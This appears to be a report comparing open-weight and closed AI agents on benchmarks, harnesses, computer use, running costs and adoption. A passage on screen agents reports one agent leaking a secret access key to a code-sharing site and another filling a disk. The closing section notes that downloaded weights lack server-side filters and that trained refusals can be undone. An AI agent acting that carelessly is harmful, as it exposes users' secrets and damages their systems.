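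The most ambitious option is to start from a base checkpoint and do all the post-training. This lets the builder decide which tools the agent learns, what counts as success and what it should refuse. Much of the software is free. Z.ai has published Slime, the reinforcement learning system behind GLM-4.5. Moonshot has published AgentENV, which ran the sandboxes for K3, under the MIT licence. AgentENV gives every sandbox its own Linux kernel, network and file system, according to Open Source For You. The American start-up Prime Intellect used its own open tools to post-train GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's smaller model, and its version beat Z.ai's on a programming test.

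Hardware is a bigger obstacle than software. During training, Moonshot stored each of Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion weights in two bytes and the matching gradient (the number that tells the software how to adjust that weight) in four:

$$1.04\times10^{12} \times (2+4) \text{ bytes} \approx 6 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Moonshot spread this over 256 Nvidia H800 chips, the smallest number its setup allowed. Running that many chips for 13.3 days, as long as the K2 Team's post-training took, would use about 82,000 chip-hours. GLM-4.5-Air has a tenth as many weights and would need about a tenth of the memory, so it is a more realistic choice for a small company. K3 isn't an option because Moonshot hasn't published its base checkpoint.

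Agents can do some of this work themselves. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent post-trains another model. Moonshot AI reports scores of 36.6 for K3, 41.4 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A builder without much expertise may therefore be able to hand part of the job to an open-weight model.

### How good the best open agents are

Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 difficult command-line tasks for agents, in fields such as software, machine learning, science and security. Automatic tests check whether the agent has completed each task. Moonshot reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

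The three scores come from tests run under different conditions. Maier points out that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort and mostly in Claude Code, while it took competitors' results from public leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own tests. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is identical to the one on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where the model ran in Codex.

One outside measurement of K3.1 Pro is higher than Moonshot's own, and another is lower. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* ranks it first with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which includes a summary of the 4.0 rankings, lists it third with 60.9%, behind Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The two results differ by about four tasks.

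With so few tasks, small differences mean little. Snorkel AI gives margins of about three points, but these cover only how much a score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. If the 66 tasks were a random sample of all command-line work, the choice of tasks would add a standard error of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{66}} \approx 0.06,$$

or six points. As far as this benchmark can tell, K3.1 Pro is level with the best closed models.

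It does much worse on two tests by Surge AI, which reports the scores in *Benchmarks*. The first, sudo L7, tests the judgement expected of a senior engineer: choosing a design, spotting hidden risks and recognising when working code still should not be released. The second, DAYJOB: Finance, sets long assignments in banking, credit and investing.

| Test | Tester | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
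|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Moonshot AI | 65.7% | 58.2% | 66.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Snorkel AI | 60.9% | 58.2% | 64.8% |
| sudo L7 | Surge AI | 16.7% | 31.1% | 45.6% |
| DAYJOB: Finance | Surge AI | 17.0% | 37.3% | 42.5% |

On the finance test, the first closed model in Surge AI's list to score at least 17% was Fable 5, released on 9 June. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days later, a longer lag than the 64 days on the Progress Index. The lag on sudo L7 is less clear, because the closed models Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder both scored 16.1%, slightly below K3.1 Pro. On that test, Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of all other developers, open or closed.

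The contrast may arise because command-line tasks are easy to check automatically, which makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. Practice tasks for good judgement are harder to build, because a program can't easily decide whether an engineer should have released something.

The scores of Z.ai's models depend heavily on the choice of test. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older and easier version, GLM-5.2 scored 82.7% and the best closed model scored 88.8%. Terminal-Bench reports that on version 3.0, released in July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 5.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 41.8% on version 4.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3%.

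Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a revision of 3.0 that removes eight tasks and repairs 19 others. The removed tasks were ones that the newest models always solved, that models refused, that had public solutions, or that still had faults. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by three points and Fable 5's by 11, so they can't explain most of the 37-point rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Z.ai must have made a much better command-line agent within two months, but the scores don't show how far the improvement extends to work unlike the benchmark.

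Open-weight agents do best when a task has clear steps. K3 led AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work across business software, with 53%, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Hugging Face's *Add LHTB (Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench) eval result* records that K3 solved only six of 46 very long command-line tasks within the 90-minute limit for each, though it earned partial credit on others.

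### How much the harness changes a score

Terminal-Bench provides a simple harness, Terminus 2, that works with any model. Comparing a model's score in Terminus 2 with its score in its developer's own harness shows how much the result depends on the software around the model. The figures below for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models come from the official 2.1 leaderboard, which Terminal-Bench and Snorkel AI both publish. The K3 figures come from Moonshot and from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard*.

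| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% (Kimi Code) | 80.9% | +7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

A developer's own harness usually adds a few points, but Google's lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by eight. The official scores have margins of two to three points, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Kimi K3's difference is also less reliable than the others, because two organisations ran the tests and may have used different settings. The model card for *Kimi K3* reports almost the same score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, in Kimi Code (67.5%) and in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent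 (67.3%).

Open-weight models may lose more performance than closed ones in an unfamiliar harness. Wizwand's *Command-line Interface Tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a table of published results, lists scores for Kimi K2.5 in four setups, ranging from 49.4% in one version of Terminus 2 to 9% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 51.7% and 58.4% in the same setups. The 9% score looks more like the result of a technical incompatibility than a lack of ability, and other models did well. Wizwand's *Coding on Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists 56.2% for Z.ai's GLM-5 in both Terminus and Claude Code.

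Even the format of the tool calls can matter. Two of the four setups used the same harness, one with calls in JSON and the other in XML, which puts tags around each item. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.4% with JSON and 38.8% with XML, while GLM-4.7 scored 37.1% with JSON and 44.9% with XML. Z.ai had trained GLM-4.5 on a format much like XML, and if it kept that format for GLM-4.7, each model may have done best with the kind of call it was trained on. Kuaishou trained KAT-Coder-V2 to work across different harnesses, which should make the model easier for outsiders to use.

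These effects are large enough to change the order of the leading models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scores 7.5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which ran in a different harness, and 0.7 points below Opus 5.5.

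## Open models that read images and operate screens

The agents that score well on Terminal-Bench work through text commands, but a lot of software offers only windows, menus and buttons. A vision-language model can operate such software much as a person does, by reading the screen and using a mouse and keyboard, which developers call computer use.

### From screenshot to click

In computer use, a model runs the ordinary agent loop but receives screenshots as its tool results. For example, MolmoWeb, a browser agent from the Allen Institute for AI, receives a task and a live web page, views a screenshot and decides what to do next (Ai2, 2026).

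Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find the March invoice in an old accounting program. The harness sends the model the request and a screenshot. The model has to work out the position of the "Invoices" tab on the screen, a skill called grounding. It then writes something like `pyautogui.click(412, 96)`, a line of Python that clicks 412 pixels from the left edge and 96 from the top. The harness runs the line, waits for the program to react and takes another screenshot. If the list of invoices has appeared, the model can type "March" into the search box. If nothing has changed, it should try something else.

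Some models can also request several actions per screenshot. This saves time, but the later actions rely on a screenshot that may be out of date.

Many agents use more than the pixels on the screen. Operating systems can provide an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons and fields in a window by name and role, and an agent with a command line can often edit a file without opening the program. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a short Python program at each step, combining clicks, the accessibility tree and system commands. Without new training, this harness raised the average score of eight models from 45.3 to 64.9 on 82 long computer tasks and roughly halved the number of steps. Computer-use scores therefore partly measure how well a model programs.

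### Small targets, long tasks and changing screens

Small targets are hard to hit because harnesses often shrink screenshots to save computation. If a harness shrinks a screen from 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, a 20-pixel icon becomes less than 7 pixels wide, and a click four pixels from its centre misses. One remedy is to let the model zoom in. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, the main test of short computer tasks. Steel.dev's own leaderboard lists the same model at 78.5% after Anthropic revised its zoom tool and the limit on tokens per turn. Anthropic ran the second test itself, so the zoom tool may explain only part of the difference.

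A model can be fairly good at locating on-screen controls and still fail most tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B scored 66.7% on a grounding test but completed only 31.6% of OSWorld's tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 122 to be genuine failures. Only nine of these failed because the agent picked the wrong position or control. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". The reviewers often disagreed about causes, but planning and checking errors far outnumbered misplaced clicks.

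Long tasks give such errors more chances to occur. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each step right and could never recover from a mistake, its chances of finishing 30 and 300 steps would be

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% on OSWorld-Verified, whose tasks take about 30 steps. It completed only 4.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators on which leading agents average more than 300 steps. If an agent had the same chance of failing at every step and could not recover, a 73.1% success rate over 30 steps would fall to about 4.4% over 300. The close match with the actual score is partly luck, because agents can correct mistakes and the newer tasks are harder in other ways too. But the agents XLANG Lab studied spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair.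 They also forgot constraints, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user.

An agent that has learned where a button usually is can fail when the layout changes. Layout changes can also break the tests. When XLANG Lab revised OSWorld in July 2025, it fixed more than 300 problems, some caused by changes to websites. For OSWorld 2.0, it ran its own copies of 31 web services, which stay the same between tests. Six of the new tasks have screens that keep moving, such as a booking page with a drifting pop-up. An agent can identify the right spot in the screenshot and still miss because the target has moved by the time it clicks.

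### Learning from recorded and simulated use

Training data for computer use also has to show where to click. The OpenCUA project, from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot, built software that records people using computers. According to XLANG Lab, the project's AgentNet dataset covers three operating systems and more than 200 applications and websites. The project turns each recording into a series of screen states, each paired with the next action, and adds written reflections on what has happened so far. The variety of programs should help a model handle unfamiliar layouts, and the reflections give it examples of checking its work.

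Training specifically for operating screens made a large difference in early models. In July 2025, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, while UI-TARS-72B, a specialised model of the same size from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, completed 27.1%. XLANG Lab attributed the success of that year's leading models mainly to large collections of recorded human computer use.

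Recording people doing tasks is slow, so developers also generate examples. The Decoder reports that Ai2 trained MolmoWeb on human demonstrations and automatically generated browsing runs, without reinforcement learning or copying from closed models. According to VentureBeat, the dataset contains 30,000 human task recordings from more than 1,100 websites, 590,000 demonstrations of individual subtasks and 2.2 million questions and answers about screenshots. The questions can train a model to read a screen without requiring it to complete a whole task.

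Simulated computers make practice easier still, because developers can reset them after every attempt and rearrange them at will, which they can't do with a live website. Microsoft Research and the University of North Carolina have built such computers for training agents, with tasks that even GPT-6 Astra got wrong, according to 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026).

### Chinese and Western models

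Among models with downloadable weights, most of those with the highest OSWorld-Verified scores come from China. The table combines official results, taken from Yutori's copy, with developer-reported figures that Steel.dev collected.

| Model | Developer | Date of result | OSWorld-Verified | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 5.0% | Yes |
| UI-TARS-72B | ByteDance, Tsinghua | July 2025 | 27.1% | Yes |
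| OpenCUA-72B | University of Hong Kong, Moonshot | October 2025 | 45.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Alibaba | November 2025 | 31.6% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 63.3% | Yes |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | Z.ai | April 2026 | 62.3% | None found |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 73.1% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 86.1% | Text-only version |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | September 2026 | 82.0% | Yes |

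General-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones. ByteDance's later UI-TARS-2 reached 53.1% in October 2025, and Kimi K2.5 passed it three months later using only the mouse and keyboard. Moonshot trained K2.5 on images and text together from pretraining onwards, and says in its *Kimi K2.5* announcement that at large scale the model's image and text abilities improved together, without one weakening the other.

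A model family known for openness may still lack open weights for its screen-reading model. Alibaba published a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 that takes only text. The version that scored 86.1% also takes images, and Alibaba offers it as a service. Steel.dev found no weights for Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo either.

The Western models built for this work are much smaller. MolmoWeb comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters and operates only a web browser. Ai2 says MolmoWeb set a record for open-weight models on four web benchmarks. According to daily.dev, it outscored Microsoft's Fara-7B, another small browser agent, but trailed the best closed models from Anthropic and Google. Ai2 built MolmoWeb around Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

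Google's Gemma models accept images, but none appears in the official OSWorld-Verified results for single models. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which is Muse Spark 1.2, is probably the strongest Western open model for operating screens. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) has no score for version 1.2, but lists 47.3% for version 1.1 and 66.9% for version 1.3.

Western developers do better at publishing training data. Ai2 released MolmoWeb's weights under an Apache 2.0 licence, along with its training data and evaluation tools. VentureBeat says no earlier open-weight visual web agent came with the data needed to reproduce it. That claim holds at most for agents built only for browsers, because OpenCUA had already published its AgentNet dataset as well as its models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot have generally released weights without the training data, so outsiders can't check how much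 of a model's score comes from training on similar tasks.

### Open and closed models on OSWorld

The table below applies the lag formula $D-T$ to computer use. It compares each open model with the first general-purpose closed model that scored at least as high. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page dates OSWorld-Verified to July 2025 and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, to June 2026.

| Open model | Test | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
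|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 63.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 (66.3%) | 64 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | OSWorld-Verified | 73.1% | GPT-5.4 (75.0%) | 46 days |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | OSWorld-Verified | 82.0% | Claude Opus 4.8 (83.4%) | 117 days |
| Kimi K3 | OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 58.3% | Claude Fable 5 (66.1%) | 48 days |

These lags are short, but most of the scores come from the developers' own tests, and a change of harness can move a lag by weeks. OSWorld-Verified is also close to its useful limit. Dong and colleagues audited 57 OSWorld failures and found that 10 came from errors in the benchmark. In eight, the scoring program rejected a valid solution, and the other two tasks were broken. One task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. If the same proportion applied to MiMo-V2.6-Pro, benchmark errors would account for about three of the 18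 points it missed. It trails Fable 5, the best closed model in the official results, by only four points.

OSWorld 2.0 separates the models better. Its 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records, take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A program checks the result of each task against an average of about 27 criteria. The partial score gives credit for each criterion met, while full completion requires all of them.

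Kimi K2.6 scored one point higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the older test. On OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, Kimi's partial score was 22.1% and Sonnet's was 41.5%. Tests of command-line agents also show a gap on long tasks that doesn't appear on short ones.

Kimi K3 then raised the best open-model score to 58.3%, a large gain for a model released three months after K2.6. Part of the gain may come from a better harness, since OpenGCUA's harness alone added almost 20 points. By 3 September 2026, K3 was again well behind GPT-6 Astra, at 72.6%, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 77.9%.

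Partial scores also make agents look more dependable than they are. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. If the same ratio holds for K3, it fully completes about 22%. No tested model completed a task expected to take a person more than 163 minutes.

### Photographs and furniture

On tests with still images, K3 looks almost equal to the best closed models of its time. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with pictures, *Kimi K3* lists 81.6% for K3, 81.2% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came within six points of Fable 5 on every visual test Moonshot reported, and sometimes beat it.

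Epoch AI found a longer lag with its own test. In a pilot, its staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part was first used. To answer, a model has to match a photographed part to a line drawing, often among several similar parts, and keep track of the order of assembly. Epoch AI reported that the top models scored around 40%.

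The full benchmark, published in September 2026, uses 60 photos from three builds. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months, or about 36 percentage points at the average rate of improvement.

That is a much larger gap than Moonshot's results suggest. Developers had less chance to prepare for Epoch's photos than for well-known public benchmarks, and Moonshot chose which tests to report. But three pieces of furniture are a narrow sample. The test also involves no clicking, so it is better evidence about reasoning from pictures than about operating a computer.

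### Software without a programming interface

Many older or specialised programs have no API, which is how programs usually exchange data. A company could automate them by scripting fixed mouse movements, but the script may fail when a window moves. A vision-language model can look for the right button each time, so it can use any program that appears on a screen, even one whose supplier has gone out of business.

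Open weights matter here because screenshots capture everything in view, and the provider of a closed service would receive all of it. Running an open model privately avoids this, and a small one can fit on a single powerful graphics card. MolmoWeb's 8 billion weights, for example, take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An agent that small suits simple browser tasks better than hours of office work.

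A screen agent can still act carelessly when it runs privately. An API can restrict a program to certain actions, but a screen agent can usually do whatever the logged-in user can. In XLANG Lab's tests, one agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still in it. Another found that the computer had about 398 megabytes free but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous.

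OpenGCUA's harness for real Mac computers instructs the model to request the user's approval before buying or deleting anything, but no code enforces this. Its developers advise people to run it only on a computer whose contents they wouldn't mind losing. An organisation that wants firmer limits can run the agent under a separate account with few permissions, or in a virtual machine that it can restore after a mistake.

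## What open models cost to run, and who uses them

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but few people own a computer that can run it. Most people who want to use it have to pay a company that has the right chips. People who run open-weight models on their own machines usually choose much smaller ones.

### Memory and computation

Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro on Kimi K3, so both have 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. At four bits (half a byte) per weight, the weights alone would fill almost ten of them:

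$$\frac{2.8\times10^{12}\times 0.5 \text{ bytes}}{141\times10^{9} \text{ bytes}} \approx 9.9.$$

The true size is somewhat larger. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores one extra byte per group to set its scale. With a scale of 1/8, for example, a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.25, the nearest value available. Moonshot also left parts of the model uncompressed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists the attention layers, the shared experts and the vision encoder among them.

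The earlier formulas for total and active parameters give the size of those parts. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 per token, so the difference between its total and active parameters is 880 experts:

$$E = \frac{2{,}800-104}{880} \approx 3.06 \text{ billion}, \qquad S = 104 - 16E \approx 55 \text{ billion}.$$

The 55 billion shared weights take up 110 gigabytes if Moonshot stores them at 16 bits each. The experts take up about 1,370 gigabytes, and their scales another 86. The total is almost 1,570 gigabytes, which takes 12 chips to hold.

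The chips also need working memory. To avoid recalculating the whole context for every new token, the software keeps some results for each token it has processed. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, 24 of K3's 93 layers store up to 576 numbers per token of context, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary. At one byte per number, a full million-token context takes about 14.5 gigabytes. vLLM, free software for serving models, can compress K3.1 Pro's working memory further.

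vLLM's recipe for *Kimi K3* recommends 16 H200s in two linked servers, which leaves room for a few dozen contexts of that length. With Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, the minimum is eight, but the recipe advises using several servers for real customer traffic. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips. Servers of this kind cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

A model can run with less memory, but much more slowly. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an experimental program that ran a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory. The other weights have to be read from slower storage, such as a disk. The 16 experts that K3 uses for each token total about 26 gigabytes. A disk that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.6 seconds to load them, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

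Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters. Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, plus some that depend on context length. A dense model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many.

This saving is mainly useful to someone with many customers. A server handling one request has to read all the active weights from memory for every token it writes, but one handling many requests together can read each weight once and use it for all the requests that need it. Because each token uses only one in 56 of K3's experts, a server has to process 56 tokens at once to give each expert an average of one token. A company with ten employees would leave most of its hardware idle most of the time.

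### Models that fit on a desk

A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but about 14 at four bits. The four-bit version fits on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a graphics card that then cost under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of these small models, a Qwen3 model from Alibaba with about 30 billion parameters, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that July, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was released less than eight months before. On graduate-level science questions, the Qwen3 model scored 71% and o1 scored 75%.

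Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any new frontier ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. But Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Published scores usually come from uncompressed models, which most people with a gaming card can't run. Epoch's list of work on open models contains no newer estimate for consumer hardware.

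A small software company's experience suggests that the lag is longer for agents. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) disputes claims that Qwen models with 27 or 35 billion parameters are close to Anthropic's Opus. Ellis's company bought an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that paid for itself in two or three months. Yet Ellis doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised, because it invents facts and gets stuck in endless loops. Both problems are worst when the model is compressed to fit a consumer card. This is one company's account, but short benchmark questions would largely miss these faults.

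Speed also limits the use of desktop machines. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports StorageReview's tests of several. The fastest for a single user, a $4,000 Corsair, generated 19.8 tokens a second. With eight requests at once, the best machine generated 40 tokens a second in total, or five for each request. An agent that writes 25,000 tokens over a long task would need 21 minutes on the Corsair just to generate them.

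The Corsair is slow because a dense model uses every weight for every token. At four bits per weight, generating 19.8 tokens a second requires reading about 270 gigabytes from memory every second. Ellis's other Qwen model has 35 billion parameters but only 3 billion active, so it needs more memory but reads only about a ninth as much data per token. Software also affects speed. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* cites "severe software and inference engine bottlenecks" that extra memory can't overcome.

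### Hosts

Any company with the chips can sell access to an open-weight model if the licence allows it. Customers pay by the token and need no special hardware. They can also change hosts without changing models, which is impossible with most closed models.

A host can charge little because many customers share its chips. If 16 chips served only one person at 300 tokens a second, about 15 times as fast as the Corsair, they would generate about 1.1 million tokens an hour. At Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro, that output would bring in about $11, or 68 cents per chip. Renting such chips costs far more, so a host needs many simultaneous requests to make money at that price.

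The same weights can give different results on different hosts. A host may compress the model further than its developer did, shorten the context or run software with bugs. K3 is particularly sensitive to how a host handles its reasoning. Moonshot warns in its announcement of *Kimi K3* that quality may become "highly unstable" unless the model gets back all its earlier reasoning at each step. vLLM's recipe recommends checking each tool call and retrying if necessary, because K3 occasionally writes one in a format that its own software can't read. A customer whose host or harness doesn't check and retry calls may blame the model for the failures. Moonshot offers a "Vendor Verifier" for checking hosts.

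Hosts also differ in how well they reuse earlier work. Each step in an agent loop sends mostly the same context as the last, so a host that caches (stores) its earlier results can skip most of the calculation. At launch, Moonshot charged $3.00 per million uncached input tokens for K3 and $0.30 per million cached ones. It says more than 90% of input tokens in programming work were cached.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 at each step, 500 of which the model writes. Over the whole task, it sends 2.95 million input tokens and writes 25,000. At K3's launch prices, the task would cost $9.23 without caching and $2.06 if 90% of the input were cached. Output accounts for 38 cents of either total. For this kind of work, a host with good caching can therefore be much cheaper than one that advertises a lower price per token.

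### Price per token and per task

The table shows prices per million tokens, without caching. The K3 prices come from Moonshot and the others from Willison.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (at launch) | Open | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | Open | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |

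K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 did and half as much as Opus 5.5. It costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so an open-weight model is not always the cheaper choice. The Highspeed version costs twice as much and is two to three times as fast.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index at 60% of the price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its price. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The comparison predates cheaper closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

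What most users care about is the price of a finished task. If a user can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{chance of success}}.$$

K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, so it is cheaper per attempt only if it uses less than twice as many tokens. This is a concern because thezvi noted that K3 typically used many more tokens than its closed rivals in comparable tests.

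The chance of success matters just as much. If both models used the same number of tokens, K3.1 Pro would cost 53% as much as Opus per finished task, based on their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from Snorkel AI (60.9% for K3.1 Pro and 64.8% for Opus). It would cost 25% more than Opus based on their scores on Surge AI's finance test (17.0% and 42.5%). Both figures understate K3.1 Pro's relative cost, because someone has to check each failed attempt, and a model that can't do a task will often fail again however many times it tries.

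*The Price of Progress* (2025) used data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI to show that, for frontier models, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition, better chips and better algorithms drove the decline. But the study also found that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best agents may not get cheaper.

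### Downloads, traffic and surveys

No one has a complete count of who uses open-weight models, because people who run them privately don't have to tell anyone. The most thorough study of downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day per model. Most of the analysis also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

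Among models released in the final year, those from Chinese developers received 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for about 14%. Models from unaffiliated individuals received 33.8% and those from international or online groups 23.8%, so most downloads were of models that weren't attributed to any one country.

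Many of those went to repackaged models. Someone who wants to run Qwen on a laptop will often download a compressed copy from a volunteer group instead of Alibaba's original. Three such groups had more than 22% of recent downloads, and one, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than any original developer. The country figures credit the group that made the copy, so they understate the use of the original developers' models. Over half of downloads are unassigned, so China's lead of 1.3 points could be larger or disappear. Longpre and colleagues also tracked national shares over time crediting the original developer, and China's share rose on that measure too.

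Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use agents. The mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was only 406 million, far too few for most of the agent tasks described earlier. Only about a fifth of downloads were for models that write text, and many of the rest were for models that make images or sort and search documents. Downloads can also undercount use, because a host can download K3.1 Pro once and serve it to thousands of customers.

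The study ends before the 2026 releases. For newer data, Lambert recommends the April 2026 *ATOM Report*, which compares the adoption of Chinese and American models. He also recommends a dashboard that tracks downloads, modified versions and use in research by region.

Model routers such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to many hosts, count tokens instead of files. Token counts are closer to real use, but Longpre and colleagues decided against OpenRouter's data because its users and models aren't typical. People who use only Claude or GPT can buy directly from the developer, so router data probably overstates the share of open models. It also leaves out everything that people run privately.

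Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. By these figures, customers paid almost five times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones. Low prices alone had apparently not drawn most users to open models, although the figures predate the leading open agents of 2026.

Surveys can reach people who run models privately. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers, and Mozilla combined the results with OpenRouter's data. But a survey of developers leaves out most office workers, and someone who tried an open model once may give the same answer as a company that relies on one every day.

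### Who gained access to agents

Software developers gained the most. With an account at a hosting provider, they can build on an agent that nearly matches the best closed ones at command-line work, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But they could already buy GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price, so they mainly gained choice and control.

Large companies, universities and governments that own or rent data-centre chips can also run such an agent privately. This is worth the money only if they have enough work to keep the chips in use, or secrets valuable enough to justify paying for chips that sit idle.

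Small organisations have a harder choice. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines can buy a desktop computer for about $4,000, but the agent it can run there is slow and needs supervision. To use K3.1 Pro instead, it has to buy or rent at least eight of the newest data-centre chips, or send the records to a host. People with ordinary laptops and no money for a hosted service have gained little more than small models that can chat, sort documents and do simple tasks.

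## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

A hospital that runs a model privately to protect its patients' records also runs it without the developer's supervision. Which safeguards the hospital's copy still has depends on where the developer put them.

| Where the safeguard is | Examples | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Monitoring, filters, account bans | Exists only where an operator chooses to run it |
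| In the model's trained behaviour | Refusing to help with a weapon | Comes with the download, but the holder can undo it |
| In the model's knowledge | Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data | Comes with the download and is harder to undo |

### Filters, monitoring and account bans

Providers of closed models often check requests and answers with classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to recognise forbidden subjects. These run on the provider's servers, so people who download a model's weights don't get them.

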